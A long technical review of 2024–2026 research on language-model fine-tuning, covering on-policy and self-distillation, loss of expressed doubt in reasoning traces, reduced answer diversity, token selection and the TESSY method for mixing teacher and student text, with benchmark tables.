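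and the target for every other token is zero. In the arithmetic example, a temperature of 1.6 with only the two likeliest words kept turns the student's probabilities of 0.9 for "is" and 0.02 for "makes" into targets of 0.915 and 0.085. The stray words disappear, while the one real alternative becomes four times as likely.

Zhang and colleagues argue that writing programs requires both effects. At some points in a program only one token is right and any other breaks the code, while at other points several tokens could each begin a valid approach. Any single temperature used at inference is a compromise between the two cases, and tuning it on the original Qwen3-30B-Instruct never raised the model's score above 43.5.

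To test whether the code had to be correct, the researchers also sampled answers at a temperature of 2 without cutting off unlikely tokens. About 62% of the answers contained no usable code, and many turned into gibberish in several languages. Training on them still raised Qwen3-30B-Instruct's score from 42.4 to 48.1, so much of the gain must come from the reshaped probabilities. This version worked only if the program running the trained model cut off unlikely tokens.

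*Does On-Policy Distillation Really Distill?* (2026) similarly attributes most of the gains from on-policy distillation to suppressing unlikely tokens that the student happens to sample. A method that uses the student's own uncertainty instead of a teacher raised Qwen3-1.7B's score on AIME 2024 by 35 points, about 17 points more than on-policy distillation did.

Training on unchecked code lowered some of the smaller models' scores. Qwen3-4B-Instruct fell from 61.3 to 55.0 on AIME 2024 and from 47.5 to 31.7 on a test of shell scripting. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct dropped from 4.7 to 0.3 on AIME 2024, often because it answered with a block of code instead of a number. The two 30B models stayed within about two points of their earlier scores on the other tests.

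### Drift from a fixed set of answers

If a model trains on its own unfiltered answers, sampled at a temperature of 1, SFT should on average change nothing, because the gradient of its loss averages to zero. Thinking Machines tested this by training Qwen3-32B on its own answers to a broad set of chat prompts. The model's IFEval score fell at every practical learning rate they tried. Lowering the rate during training stopped the decline, but the score had not recovered when the rate reached zero.

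They suggest that the cause is the limited number of samples. In the arithmetic example, the student writes "makes" 2% of the time, so 100 answers contain it twice on average, but there is a 13% chance that none of them do. In that case, a student that fitted the answers closely would stop using the word. Each batch has many small chance deviations like this, and each one moves the weights a little, which makes the remaining answers off-policy.

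Fresh samples reduce the problem, as Chen and colleagues found with Iterative-SFT, but without a check or a teacher, the target moves with the student and random changes can accumulate. Checking the answers gives the updates a consistent direction, and a fixed teacher, such as the starting model in on-policy distillation, corrects the student when it drifts. Zhang and colleagues' method also has a consistent direction, because cutting off unlikely tokens changes the target in the same way in every batch. This may be why unchecked answers helped their models at programming but harmed Qwen3-32B's ability to follow instructions.

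A student can drift when trained on its own text, but that text may still be the safest choice. When Thinking Machines trained Qwen3-8B on company documents, mixing in the model's own chat answers preserved its chat abilities better than mixing in answers from the larger Qwen3-32B.

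## Self-distillation from a reference answer

A student trained with rejection sampling learns nothing from problems it never solves, but a reference answer can let it learn from them. With a solution in its prompt, a model can often explain a problem it could not have solved alone, largely in its own words. STaR used an early version of this idea, in which the hint contained only the final answer. Later methods show the model a whole solution written by a person or a stronger model. The developer can then train the student on what it writes with the solution in its prompt. Alternatively, the student writes without the solution, and a copy of the same model grades each token with the solution in its prompt.

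### Rewriting the reference

Yang, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Distillation Bridges Distribution Gap in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, had the student rewrite existing training data before learning from it:

1. The student receives the question and the dataset's answer, with an instruction to use that answer as a guide and write its own response.
2. For mathematics, a program compares the final answer in the rewrite with the one in the reference.
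3. If they agree, the rewrite becomes the label. If they don't, the original answer stays as the label.
4. SFT trains the student on these labels, with the reference removed from the prompt.

The fallback in step 3 keeps every question in the training set, which rejection sampling can't do. But it leaves the unfamiliar wording in place on the problems where the student had the most trouble following the solution.

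Most of the experiments trained Llama-2-7b-chat, a 2023 model, with LoRA. The table compares training on the original answers with training on the rewrites. OpenFunctions tests whether a model can call software tools correctly, and MagiCoder is a set of programming exercises.

| Training data | Labels | OpenFunctions | GSM8K | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | 19.6 | 29.4 | 13.4 |
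| OpenFunctions | Original | 34.8 | 21.5 | 9.8 |
| OpenFunctions | Rewritten | 36.6 | 29.1 | 15.2 |
| GSM8K | Original | 17.9 | 31.9 | 12.2 |
| GSM8K | Rewritten | 17.9 | 34.4 | 14.6 |
| MagiCoder | Original | 3.6 | 23.2 | 18.9 |
| MagiCoder | Rewritten | 8.0 | 24.9 | 18.3 |

The student learned each task about as well from the rewrites as from the reference answers, and usually forgot less. After training on rewritten OpenFunctions answers, it kept nearly all of its accuracy on GSM8K. But training on MagiCoder cut its tool-use score by more than half with either kind of label.

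Training on the rewrites also preserved more of the model's safety behavior than training on the original GSM8K solutions. The starting model responded safely to 99.8% of a set of harmful requests. This fell to 82.1% after training on the original solutions and to 87.1% after training on the rewrites. In a GPT-4 comparison of chat ability, the win rate fell from 66.0% to 23.4% with the original solutions but was 66.7% with the rewrites. GSM8K's solutions are short, so part of that gap may reflect GPT-4's bias toward longer answers.

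When Yang and colleagues mixed original answers with rewrites, forgetting decreased steadily as the share of rewrites rose. This trend is better evidence for their explanation than any single comparison. Rewrites helped a newer model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, less. Its GSM8K score fell from 81.6 to 77.8 after training on the original OpenFunctions answers and to 79.5 after training on rewrites, so more than half of the loss remained.

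### A demonstration turns the model into its own teacher

Rewrites are a fixed set of labels, so they become off-policy as soon as training changes the student. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, avoid this by combining the reference answer with on-policy distillation. The teacher and the student start as the same model. The teacher's prompt contains the question and a demonstration, which is an expert's answer, and asks for a response of its own. The student's prompt contains only the question. The student writes an answer, both models compute their probabilities for each next token, and training reduces

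$$L(\theta) = D_{\text{KL}}\big(p_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,p_\phi(\cdot \mid x, c)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the question, $c$ is the demonstration, $\theta$ are the student's weights and $\phi$ are the teacher's.

Suppose a student model answers 7 + 5 with "That is 13". Without the demonstration, the model gives "is" a probability of 0.9 and "13" a probability of 0.3. With the demonstration, it gives them 0.88 and 0.01. On-policy distillation then gives "is" a score of −0.02 and "13" a score of −3.40. Nearly all of the correction applies to the wrong sum because the teacher and student tend to use the same wording.

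In practice, Shenfeld and colleagues got better results with forward KL than with the reverse KL in the formula. They also let the teacher follow the student slowly. After each update, the teacher's weights become

$$\phi \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,\phi + \alpha\,\theta$$

where $\alpha$ is a small number. A frozen teacher ($\alpha = 0$) gave worse results because it never benefited from what the student had learned. A teacher with the student's current weights ($\alpha = 1$) made training unstable.

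The method assumes that a demonstration in the prompt makes the model much better at the task without changing its writing much. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on a tool-use task, a demonstration raised accuracy from 42% to 100%. This gain is unsurprising because the prompt contained the answer, but the researchers also read 50 of the reasoning traces and found all of them sound. The teacher, which is the model with the demonstration in its prompt, had a KL divergence of 0.68 from the starting model, compared with 1.26 for a student trained by SFT on the same demonstrations.

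The student learned more from self-distillation than from SFT on chemistry questions, tool use and medical questions, with little forgetting. A student trained this way on the three tasks in turn kept each skill while learning the next, whereas one trained with SFT lost the earlier skills. The researchers also trained a student on a fixed set of answers written by the same kind of teacher. This worked better than SFT on the demonstrations but worse than having the teacher grade the student's own text, so the teacher's quality does not explain the whole gain.

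Self-distillation can also teach a model new facts. The researchers collected Wikipedia articles on natural disasters of 2025, which happened after the model's training data ended, and had GPT-5 write questions and answers about them. The indirect questions in the table include which countries needed humanitarian aid that year.

| Method | Every detail correct | Indirect questions |
|---|---|---|
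| None (starting model) | 0 | 0 |
| Training on the text of the articles | 9 | 7 |
| SFT on questions and answers | 80 | 80 |
| Self-distillation | 89 | 98 |
| Starting model with the right article in its prompt | 91 | 100 |

The student got every detail right on 89% of the questions when the teacher was given both the article and the answer to the question, but on only 75% when the teacher was given the article alone.

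Another experiment used about 20,000 medical answers that contained no reasoning traces. SFT on these answers lowered the accuracy of Olmo-3-7B-Think, a reasoning model, from 31.2% to 23.5% and shortened its responses from 4,612 to 3,273 tokens. Self-distillation raised accuracy to 43.7% and shortened responses less, to 4,180 tokens, because the teacher still reasoned at length before answering.

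Shenfeld and colleagues measured forgetting with six benchmarks of general knowledge, common sense, instruction following and short programs. None of them requires a long mathematical solution, and in the May 2026 experiments, training on another model's text did the most damage on problems that do.

### Reasoning without doubt

A model that has seen the solution has little need to check its own steps. In *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) measured how seeing the solution changes a model's writing. They gave DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B different amounts of help on 100 mathematics problems that it had solved in one to four of eight attempts, and counted its uses of ten words that often express doubt, including "wait", "hmm" and "maybe".

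| Help in the prompt | Accuracy | Length in tokens | Doubt words |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 13,054 | 182.5 |
| A solution without its reasoning trace | 78% | 12,036 | 159.8 |
| An answer the model wrote after seeing a full solution | 95% | 2,808 | 24.1 |
| A full solution, reasoning trace included | 98% | 1,873 | 8.8 |

When given the full solution, the model wrote one seventh as much and used doubt words about a third as often per token. The shorter length therefore explains only part of the drop in doubt words.

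Kim and colleagues tested whether learning this style would harm a student by training the same model on 800 of its own correct answers. One set came from ordinary prompts and the other from prompts that included a full solution.

| Training labels | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 54.8 | 37.9 | 92.2 |
| Own answers, written without help | 51.0 | 40.0 | 90.9 |
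| Own answers, written with a full solution in view | 20.2 | 12.7 | 65.5 |

The student wrote all the labels, and all were correct, yet training on the second set reduced its accuracy on AIME by more than half. The answers in that set were also about six times shorter, so this experiment can't separate the effect of expressing less doubt from the effect of giving shorter answers.

An earlier paper by the same group, *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (Kim, Luo and colleagues, 2026), comes closer. The researchers gave the models no solutions. They told each model to proceed directly without expressing doubt, collected 800 of its correct traces, and then trained the model on those traces with the instruction removed.

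| Model | AIME 2024 before | AIME 2024 after | Problems lost, out of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-32B | 80.0 | 43.3 | 11 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B | 50.0 | 30.0 | 6 |
| Qwen3-14B-Base | 16.7 | 10.0 | 2 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 16.7 | 3.3 | 4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 13.3 | 6.7 | 2 |

The last three models solved only slightly fewer problems after training, so chance could explain much of their decline. Chance is a much less likely explanation for the losses of the two DeepSeek reasoning models. Training on 800 traces is not harmful in itself, since the 7B model lost less than four points when trained on its ordinary traces in the other experiment.

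The pirate answers, which models also wrote under a special instruction, did little or no harm. The contrast supports the idea that, in a reasoning style, habits of checking matter more for accuracy than vocabulary does.

Kim and colleagues also tested whether expressing doubt helps a model correct its mistakes. They cut off wrong answers by two Qwen3 models that had only been pretrained, inserted a phrase such as "Wait, is that correct?" and let the models continue. About 15% of the answers then ended correctly, more than when the models continued without the phrase. In four reasoning models, however, only about a quarter of the spontaneous corrections that began with a suspicion occurred in reasoning that had gone wrong. A student that doubts less therefore loses mostly unnecessary doubts, but also some that would have exposed an error.

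### Losses under on-policy self-distillation

Training on the student's own text does not prevent this loss, because the teacher that scores the text is still given the solution. Kim and colleagues measured the KL divergence between the two models at each word. It was higher at words that express doubt, ranging from 1.9 times the average for "Wait" to 6.8 times for "Hmm". Training reduces these gaps by making the student less likely to use these words.

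In one study, several models were trained on about 14,000 mathematics problems with SDPO, a form of on-policy self-distillation in which the teacher sees a correct solution. On AIME 2024, accuracy fell by about 41% for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, 46% for Qwen3-1.7B and 12% for Qwen3-8B. GRPO raised the DeepSeek model's score slightly, from 54.7 to 56.0.

One AIME problem is to count the ways to fill a grid of two rows and three columns with digits so that the rows and columns meet two conditions on their sums. The self-distilled student correctly found that the digits in each column must add up to 9. It then counted ten choices for each column and answered 1,000, ignoring the condition that the top row's digits must add up to 8. The student trained with GRPO kept checking the constraints and reached the correct answer, 45.

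To test the role of doubt more directly, Kim and colleagues ran GRPO with a penalty on the ten doubt words. Answers became shorter and accuracy fell, though by less than under self-distillation. So suppressing doubt causes some of the accuracy loss under self-distillation, but there may be other causes. The models could also express doubt in words that were not on the list.

Removing the reasoning trace from the reference solution reduced the damage, but the students still finished below their starting scores. Asking the teacher to express as much uncertainty as possible helped less. Its answers then had 31.4 doubt words on average, up from 8.8 but far below the usual 182.5, and the student still got much worse. The same effect could explain why Qwen3-8B lost accuracy when Huang and colleagues trained it on answers it had written while seeing the teacher's answer.

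Self-distillation improved accuracy and shortened answers in earlier work on chemistry. Kim and colleagues attribute the different result in mathematics to the range of problems. The chemistry set has 2,400 questions of six types, and the test questions are of the same types. The mathematics problems are far more varied, and the tests contain unfamiliar ones.

They checked this by training Qwen3-8B, with its reasoning mode switched off, on 1 to 512 mathematics problems. With up to 128 problems, self-distillation quickly raised the training score and made answers up to eight times shorter. With 512, it fell behind GRPO. On new problems, the smallest training sets hurt performance the most. Self-distillation on a narrow training set can therefore look very efficient while the student's performance on other problems falls the most.

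### Less varied answers

Even when self-distillation raises average accuracy, it can make a student's attempts more alike. Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville (2026), in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity*, studied the case where the demonstrations are correct answers sampled from the student itself. They derived the distribution that an ideal student would reach under reverse KL:

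$$p^*(y \mid x) \propto p_0(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{1}{1+\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_c\Big[\log\frac{p_0(y \mid x, c)}{p_0(y \mid x)}\Big]\Big)$$

Here $p_0$ is the starting model, $c$ is a sampled demonstration and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. The logarithm measures how much a demonstration raises the probability of answer $y$. Under reinforcement learning, the exponential contains only the reward, so correct answers keep the same relative probabilities as in the starting model.

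Suppose the student from the earlier example always answers correctly, using algebra in 90% of its answers and a diagram in 10%. Demonstrations sampled from its answers have the same proportions. The teacher uses a diagram 5% of the time after an algebra demonstration and 55% of the time after a diagram demonstration, so its average over the demonstrations is still 10%. But reverse KL averages logarithms, which gives great weight to the many demonstrations that make a diagram unlikely. With $\beta$ at zero, the ideal student uses a diagram only 6.7% of the time. If the teacher then follows the student, the share can shrink again.

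In this example, forward KL would keep the share at 10%, because the student that minimizes it matches the plain average of the teacher's distributions. The choice of divergence may therefore matter more for variety than for accuracy.

Nicolicioiu and colleagues compared self-distillation with GRPO on four sets of multiple-choice science questions. The table gives average scores for one attempt and for the best of sixteen (pass@16).

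| Model | Training | One attempt | Pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | GRPO | 71.9 | 83.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | Self-distillation | 72.7 | 78.7 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | GRPO | 62.0 | 84.0 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | Self-distillation | 69.1 | 75.5 |

Self-distillation was better on single attempts, but extra attempts helped it much less. However, multiple-choice questions exaggerate the value of variety, because a model that guesses at random among four options will almost certainly pick the right answer at least once in sixteen tries.

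A second experiment avoids this problem. Qwen3-1.7B had to find a path through a network in which each route passed through one category of things, such as birds or fruits. Some routes in the training networks were short and easy, and others were long. The self-distilled student used the fewest categories and failed almost completely on new networks in which some routes were broken, while students that had explored more routes could solve them.

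More varied demonstrations did not help. Nicolicioiu and colleagues tried increasingly varied sets of correct paths from other models, but each set still produced a student with little variety. Averaging the grades of three teachers, each with a different demonstration, did not raise pass@16 on the science questions either.

Shenfeld and colleagues, by contrast, found that self-distillation improved their students' results at every number of attempts up to 128. They compared these students with the starting model and with models trained by SFT, but not with models trained by reinforcement learning. They also used forward KL and demonstrations that the student did not generate. A self-distilled student may well solve more problems than before and still explore less than one trained with GRPO.

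### Hard problems and token selection

A student model can put the reference solution to an easy problem in its own words, but on a hard problem it tends to copy. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reasoning via Dynamic Token Selection for Distribution-Aligned Self-Distillation*, show this on a problem that asks how many vertical asymptotes a curve has. Without the reference, the student answered one instead of two. With the reference in view, it got the right answer but repeated most of the reference's sentences word for word, so much of the resulting training label was not in the student's own wording.

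They then measured the mismatch in rewrites by Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on problems from MATH. Tokens that the student on its own gave a probability below 0.4 made up 9.1% of the text on easy problems and 12.9% on hard ones. Training on rewrites for easy problems improved the student, but training on those for the hardest problems lowered its overall accuracy by 7%.

Some of these unlikely tokens contain the step the student was missing, so leaving them all out would remove the lesson as well as the unfamiliar style. Zhang and colleagues choose between them while the model is writing:

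1. The model with the reference in its prompt lists its six most likely next tokens.
2. The same model without the reference gives each of the six a probability.
3. The program takes the first token on the list to which the model without the reference gives more than 0.2.
4. If no token passes, the program takes the first one on the list, however unlikely it is.
5. The developer keeps the finished text as a label only if its final answer is correct.

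In the arithmetic example, suppose the model with the reference ranks "makes" first and "is" second. Without the reference, the model gives "makes" a probability of 0.02 and "is" 0.9, so the program writes "is". If the next step instead needs a theorem that the student would never have produced on its own, all six candidates are likely to fail the test, and step 4 keeps the theorem.

The table compares this method with plain rewriting and with rewriting that leaves unlikely tokens out of the loss, as Wu and colleagues did when training on human solutions. MBPP is a set of Python exercises.

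| Student and test | Starting model | Plain rewriting | Unlikely tokens left out | Token selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, MATH | 36.0 | 38.4 | 38.8 | 41.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, MBPP | 47.0 | 46.6 | 49.0 | 50.4 |
| Qwen3-4B, MATH | 63.0 | 67.0 | 69.2 | 70.2 |
| Qwen3-4B, MBPP | 61.4 | 53.2 | 55.6 | 63.2 |
| Gemma-2-2B, MATH | 22.0 | 24.8 | 24.8 | 27.4 |
| Gemma-2-2B, MBPP | 37.0 | 36.4 | 36.4 | 38.0 |

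Plain rewriting made all three students worse at Python, most of all Qwen3-4B, but token selection turned each loss into a small gain. Token selection rejected unfamiliar top-ranked candidates at only 2.2% of positions, so a small share of the tokens probably caused much of the harm. The share of unlikely tokens fell from 10.6% to 4.1% and barely increased as difficulty increased.

The advantage over other token-level methods was often small. Another method that mixes the two models' predictions scored slightly higher with Llama-3.2-3B on MATH, at 41.8. Zhang and colleagues worked with fairly short solutions, so their results don't show whether token selection preserves expressions of doubt in long reasoning traces. It could preserve them only where the model that has seen the answer still ranks a word such as "wait" among its six most likely tokens.

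### Learning and forgetting in 1,200 runs

Experiments have given conflicting results on whether the teacher's weights should be updated to follow the student's. Shenfeld and colleagues got better results with such updates, while Kim and colleagues found that even slow updates made the loss of doubt worse. In their account, as the student becomes more confident, so does the teacher, which then trains the student to be even more confident.

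Zuin, Huet and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Self-Distillation*, tested such choices together instead of one at a time. They varied which model generates the training text (the student or the teacher that sees the reference), how fast the teacher follows the student (not at all, or at one of four speeds), and whether training uses forward or reverse KL. They ran all 20 combinations on five tasks with Qwen2.5-7B and Ministral-3-3B, using three learning rates and two random seeds, for a total of 1,200 runs.

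Two of the tasks contradict what the models already know. In one, all numbers are in base nine, with no mention of this in the question. In the other, directions are rotated by 90 degrees, so "down" means left. Before training, both models solved fewer than 2% of the rotated problems.

How quickly the teacher followed the student affected learning on every task. Accuracy on the new task rose as the teacher followed faster, up to a speed that depended on the task and the model, and then fell. A moving teacher can therefore be better than a frozen one in one experiment and worse in another, which may explain the disagreement.

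Whether the student or the teacher wrote the text mattered mainly on the contradictory tasks, where students learned much more from the teacher's text, with almost no extra forgetting. A likely reason is that a student that still calculates in base ten writes text that even a well-informed teacher has trouble correcting usefully. On-policy text is therefore a poor choice when the student has to abandon a rule it currently follows.

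The students learned slightly more with forward KL than with reverse KL, but forward KL increased forgetting in only one of the two models. On most tasks, they learned the most from SFT on the reference answers, which usually caused more forgetting than self-distillation at the same level of learning. Zuin and colleagues measured forgetting with five benchmarks of knowledge, common sense and instruction following. Like the tests that Shenfeld and colleagues used, these benchmarks would probably not detect a loss of long mathematical reasoning.

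### Merging weight changes instead

Self-distillation tries to limit forgetting by changing the training text. The merging method of Wu, Zhang and Raghunathan, which outperformed on-policy self-distillation, changes the starting point instead. It takes the weight change that an earlier checkpoint learned and adds it to the finished model:

$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \theta_{\text{finished}} + (\theta'_{\text{early}} - \theta_{\text{early}})$$

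Here $\theta_{\text{early}}$ are the earlier checkpoint's weights before training on the new data, and $\theta'_{\text{early}}$ are its weights afterwards.

The training text in this method is off-policy, so on-policy text can't be the only way to limit forgetting. However, merging requires a suitable earlier checkpoint, which a developer may not have, and a change learned in one set of weights may not transfer to another if the two differ greatly.

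### When to use self-distillation

Self-distillation is most useful when a developer wants to teach a narrow skill or a body of facts and has trustworthy answers but no automatic way to grade new ones. Medical questions and company documents are typical cases. If a program can check answers, reinforcement learning is the safer choice for varied mathematics problems or for uses that rely on many different attempts.

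The student also has to be good at learning from an example in its prompt. Shenfeld and colleagues found that self-distillation did worse than SFT on the chemistry questions with a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, but beat it by four points with the 7-billion model and by seven with the 14-billion model. They also had difficulty getting a model to reason at length if it didn't already, because a demonstration changes the teacher's behavior too little.

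The on-policy form needs about 2.5 times as much computation as SFT and takes four times as long. Rewriting takes less computation because the student writes each label only once, and it is sensible to try first when the student can easily follow the reference solutions. For a model that already reasons well, the developer should leave the reasoning trace out of the reference and test the student on hard, unfamiliar problems during training. A sharp fall in answer length is an early sign that the student has stopped checking its work.

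Students sometimes also pick up phrases that make sense only when the reference is in the prompt, such as "Based on the text" at the start of an answer to a question that included no text. Shenfeld and colleagues removed most of these phrases by leaving the first few tokens of each answer out of the loss.

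## Teacher content in the student's words

Self-distillation relies on the student to put a reference solution into its own words, but on hard problems the student tends to copy the reference. A developer can instead have the stronger model supply the solution and the student write the text around it. Huang and colleagues designed such a method, TESSY, after training on GPT-OSS-120B's answers made Qwen3-8B worse at programming.

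### Dividing a trace between two models

Huang and colleagues sort the tokens of a label into two groups. Capability tokens, such as code and numbers, do the work of solving the task. Style tokens, such as "wait" and "but", set the tone or connect the steps. The SFT loss is a sum over tokens, so it splits into two parts:

$$L_{\text{SFT}} = \underbrace{-\sum_{t \in \text{capability}} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}_{L_{\text{cap}}} \;\; \underbrace{-\sum_{t \in \text{style}} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}_{L_{\text{sty}}}$$

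In the arithmetic example, the teacher's answer "That makes 12" has a loss of 4.83, and only 0.69 of it comes from the token "12". If the student writes "That is" and the teacher adds "12", the student's probability for "12" rises from 0.5 to 0.7, so the loss on that token falls to 0.36. The loss on the whole answer is then 0.69, and "12" accounts for about half of it instead of 14%.

TESSY builds each label this way, with the two models taking turns:

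1. The student writes up to 20 tokens, usually starting with a phrase such as "Okay, let's see".
2. A small model called a boundary predictor classifies each token, and the program cuts the text at the first capability token.
3. If the program cut anything, the teacher continues from there. If all the tokens were style, the student keeps writing.
4. The teacher also writes up to 20 tokens. A second predictor finds the first style token, the program cuts the text there, and the student takes over again.
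5. Once the reasoning is complete, the student writes the whole final answer.

The predictors are fine-tuned versions of Qwen3-0.6B-Base. For their training data, GPT-OSS-120B marked the style phrases in 100,000 passages of reasoning from each model.

The two models exchange text rather than probabilities, so they can have different tokenizers. When they do, the program drops the last word of each span in case it is incomplete. But the developer needs a teacher that can continue unfinished reasoning written partly by another model, and a company that sells only complete answers may not offer one.

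### A worked example

Huang and colleagues illustrate the method with a programming problem. The task is to find the smallest number of operations needed to delete a string of letters. Each operation can delete any one section that is a palindrome, meaning that it reads the same in both directions.

Let $d_{i,j}$ be the answer for the section from letter $i$ to letter $j$. GPT-OSS-120B finds two useful moves. It can delete the first letter by itself, which costs one operation, or pair it with a later identical letter $k$:

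$$d_{i,j} = \min\big(1 + d_{i+1,j},\;\; d_{i+1,k-1} + d_{k+1,j}\big)$$

Deleting the pair needs no extra operation if there are letters between the two, because the last palindrome deleted from the middle can include both. For "aba", the first move gives a total of 3 operations, because the remaining "ba" needs 2, and the second gives the correct answer, 1.

Qwen3-8B generates a candidate formula that takes the smallest of $d_{i,j-1}$, $d_{i+1,j}$ and $d_{i+1,j-1}$. This formula never adds anything for an operation, so it gives at most 1 for "ab", which needs 2.

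In the TESSY version, the student opens with "Okay, let's see" and later writes "For example", and the teacher fills in the first move. The student then writes "Alternatively, here's an idea", and the teacher adds the second move. The finished trace contains the teacher's formulas but reads much like the student's writing.

### Results for Qwen3-8B

Training on 80,000 TESSY examples improved the student on every programming benchmark.

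| Test | Starting model | After TESSY |
|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench-V5 | 55.09 | 62.87 |
| LiveCodeBench-V6 | 49.58 | 55.43 |
| LiveCodeBench-Pro | 25.35 | 36.69 |
| OJBench | 18.75 | 25.43 |
| AIME 2024 | 76.67 | 80.42 |
| AIME 2025 | 69.17 | 70.10 |
| OlympiadBench | 69.81 | 69.80 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 60.16 | 59.34 |

The last four tests cover mathematics and science, which the training data did not include. The student's scores on them stayed about the same, except for a gain on AIME 2024 and a small loss on GPQA-Diamond.

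The teacher wrote about 78% of the tokens in TESSY's labels, yet training on these labels did none of the harm that training on the half-and-half mixture of whole answers did. The 22% that the student wrote seems to matter far more than its share suggests.

TESSY also helped when the researchers kept only labels with correct answers. Qwen3-8B's score on GPQA-Diamond rose from 60.16 to 62.88 after training on 3,000 science questions, whereas training on the teacher's own correct answers lowered it.

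### Who writes the final answer

In one variant, the teacher and student wrote the reasoning together, and then the teacher wrote the final answer. The table compares this variant with the other ways of dividing the work.

| Reasoning | Final answer | LiveCodeBench-Pro | OJBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | Teacher | 22.10 | 8.73 |
| Teacher | Student | 24.36 | 12.50 |
| Both, taking turns | Teacher | 24.36 | 11.85 |
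| Both, taking turns | Student | 36.69 | 25.43 |

Changing only the reasoning or only the final answer raised scores by two to four points but left the student below its starting scores of 25.35 and 18.75. Changing both added about 15 points on LiveCodeBench-Pro and 17 on OJBench. The alternating reasoning alone is therefore not enough, even though it makes up most of the text.

These results also suggest that switching models partway through a label does not cause the harm, since TESSY switches every few words without this effect. A change of style between the reasoning and the answer is a more likely cause, because GPT-OSS-120B's final answers include numbered sections and correctness proofs that Qwen3-8B's lack.

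### Other teachers, students and sibling models

TESSY's advantage over training on the teacher's answers alone varied greatly with the teacher. It was 16.79 points with GPT-OSS-120B, 3.45 with DeepSeek-R1 and 1.07 with Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking, which is from the same model family as the student.

Huang and colleagues attribute the differences to how far each teacher's text is from the student's. They measured similarity by comparing word frequencies, where a score of 1 means identical proportions. Qwen3-235B was the most similar to Qwen3-8B, at 0.899. But DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B had nearly the same scores, 0.846 and 0.849, so word frequencies don't explain why TESSY helped much more with GPT-OSS-120B than with DeepSeek-R1.

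Other student models also improved. Qwen3-30B-A3B gained 6.37 points on LiveCodeBench-Pro and 10.13 on OJBench, much more than it had with the teacher's answers alone. The weaker DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B rose from 34.73 to 52.10 on LiveCodeBench-V5, compared with 38.32 after training on the teacher's answers. On OJBench, it scored just one point higher than it did with teacher-only training.

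To test how closely the style has to match the student's, the researchers trained two Qwen3 students on each other's data. Qwen3-8B scored 1.94 points lower on OJBench when Qwen3-30B-A3B wrote the student's share of the labels, even though Qwen3-30B-A3B is better at programming. Qwen3-30B-A3B scored 2.8 points lower with Qwen3-8B's data, though that data may also have been of lower quality.

Losses this small could come partly from chance differences between training runs. They are also much smaller than the gains from TESSY, so a sibling model can probably stand in for the student with only a modest loss in performance. This roughly agrees with de la Fuente and Conmy's results for rewrites by a larger Qwen model.

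### Asking the teacher to imitate the student

Running two models in turns is slow, so Huang and colleagues tried the simpler approach of asking the teacher to write like the student. They showed GPT-OSS-120B an example of Qwen3-8B's writing. The teacher's final answers looked very similar to the student's, but training on them still made Qwen3-8B much worse. Huang and colleagues suspect that a prompt can't control the style of a long reasoning trace.

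Another simple remedy was to give the new data its own system prompt during both training and testing. This reversed part of the drop in scores caused by training on the teacher's answers, but the student still scored lower than it had before training on both LiveCodeBench-Pro and OJBench.

Imitation worked better with shorter mathematical solutions. In *The Quality-Utility Paradox*, Qian, Yang and colleagues (2026) collected correct solutions to about 34,000 problems from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, then had stronger models fix flaws in the reasoning. The table gives the perplexity of each set of solutions under the student, and the student's average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks after training on that set.

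| Training labels | Perplexity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2's own solutions | 2.69 | 30.02 |
| Student's solutions corrected by GPT-5.2 | 1.85 | 34.06 |
| Student's own solutions | 1.52 | 37.06 |
| Corrected by GPT-5.2 in the student's style | 1.78 | 38.21 |
| Corrected by Qwen2.5-Math-72B in the student's style | 1.46 | 39.12 |

Solutions with GPT-5.2's ordinary corrections were worse training data than the uncorrected originals. When GPT-5.2 kept to the student's style, its corrections helped slightly. With this change, perplexity fell only from 1.85 to 1.78, while accuracy rose by four points.

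But the ranking depends on the training method. These students trained with the variant of SFT that multiplies each token's loss by its probability. With ordinary SFT, GPT-5.2's own solutions did slightly better than the student's (23.26 against 22.74), though its corrections still did worst of the three (19.60). The stronger models also had little of substance to correct, because the student had already reached the right answer to every problem.

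Ishmam and Marino (2026), in *Teaching Agents in their Own Style*, tested the idea on tasks that their student, Qwen3.5-4B acting as a web-browsing agent, had failed. For each task, GPT-5.5 found the first wrong step and rewrote the reasoning, plan, notes and action from that step onward. In these raw corrections, the actions accounted for only a few percent of the SFT loss, and the wording around them for most of the rest.

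| Who wrote the corrections | Tasks completed after training |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 takes over and finishes the task | 17.5% |
| Student alone | 24.3% |
| GPT-5.5, then the student rewords them | 25.9% |
| GPT-5.5 in its own style | 33.0% |
| GPT-5.5, shown examples of the student's writing | 41.1% |

Imitating the student added eight points, about twice the standard error of the difference. Having the student do the rewording lost most of the benefit of the correction, probably because a small model often drops part of the reasoning. This student had already trained on GPT-5.5's successful attempts, so its style was partly the teacher's. That may be why a few examples were enough here but not for Qwen3-8B's long traces.

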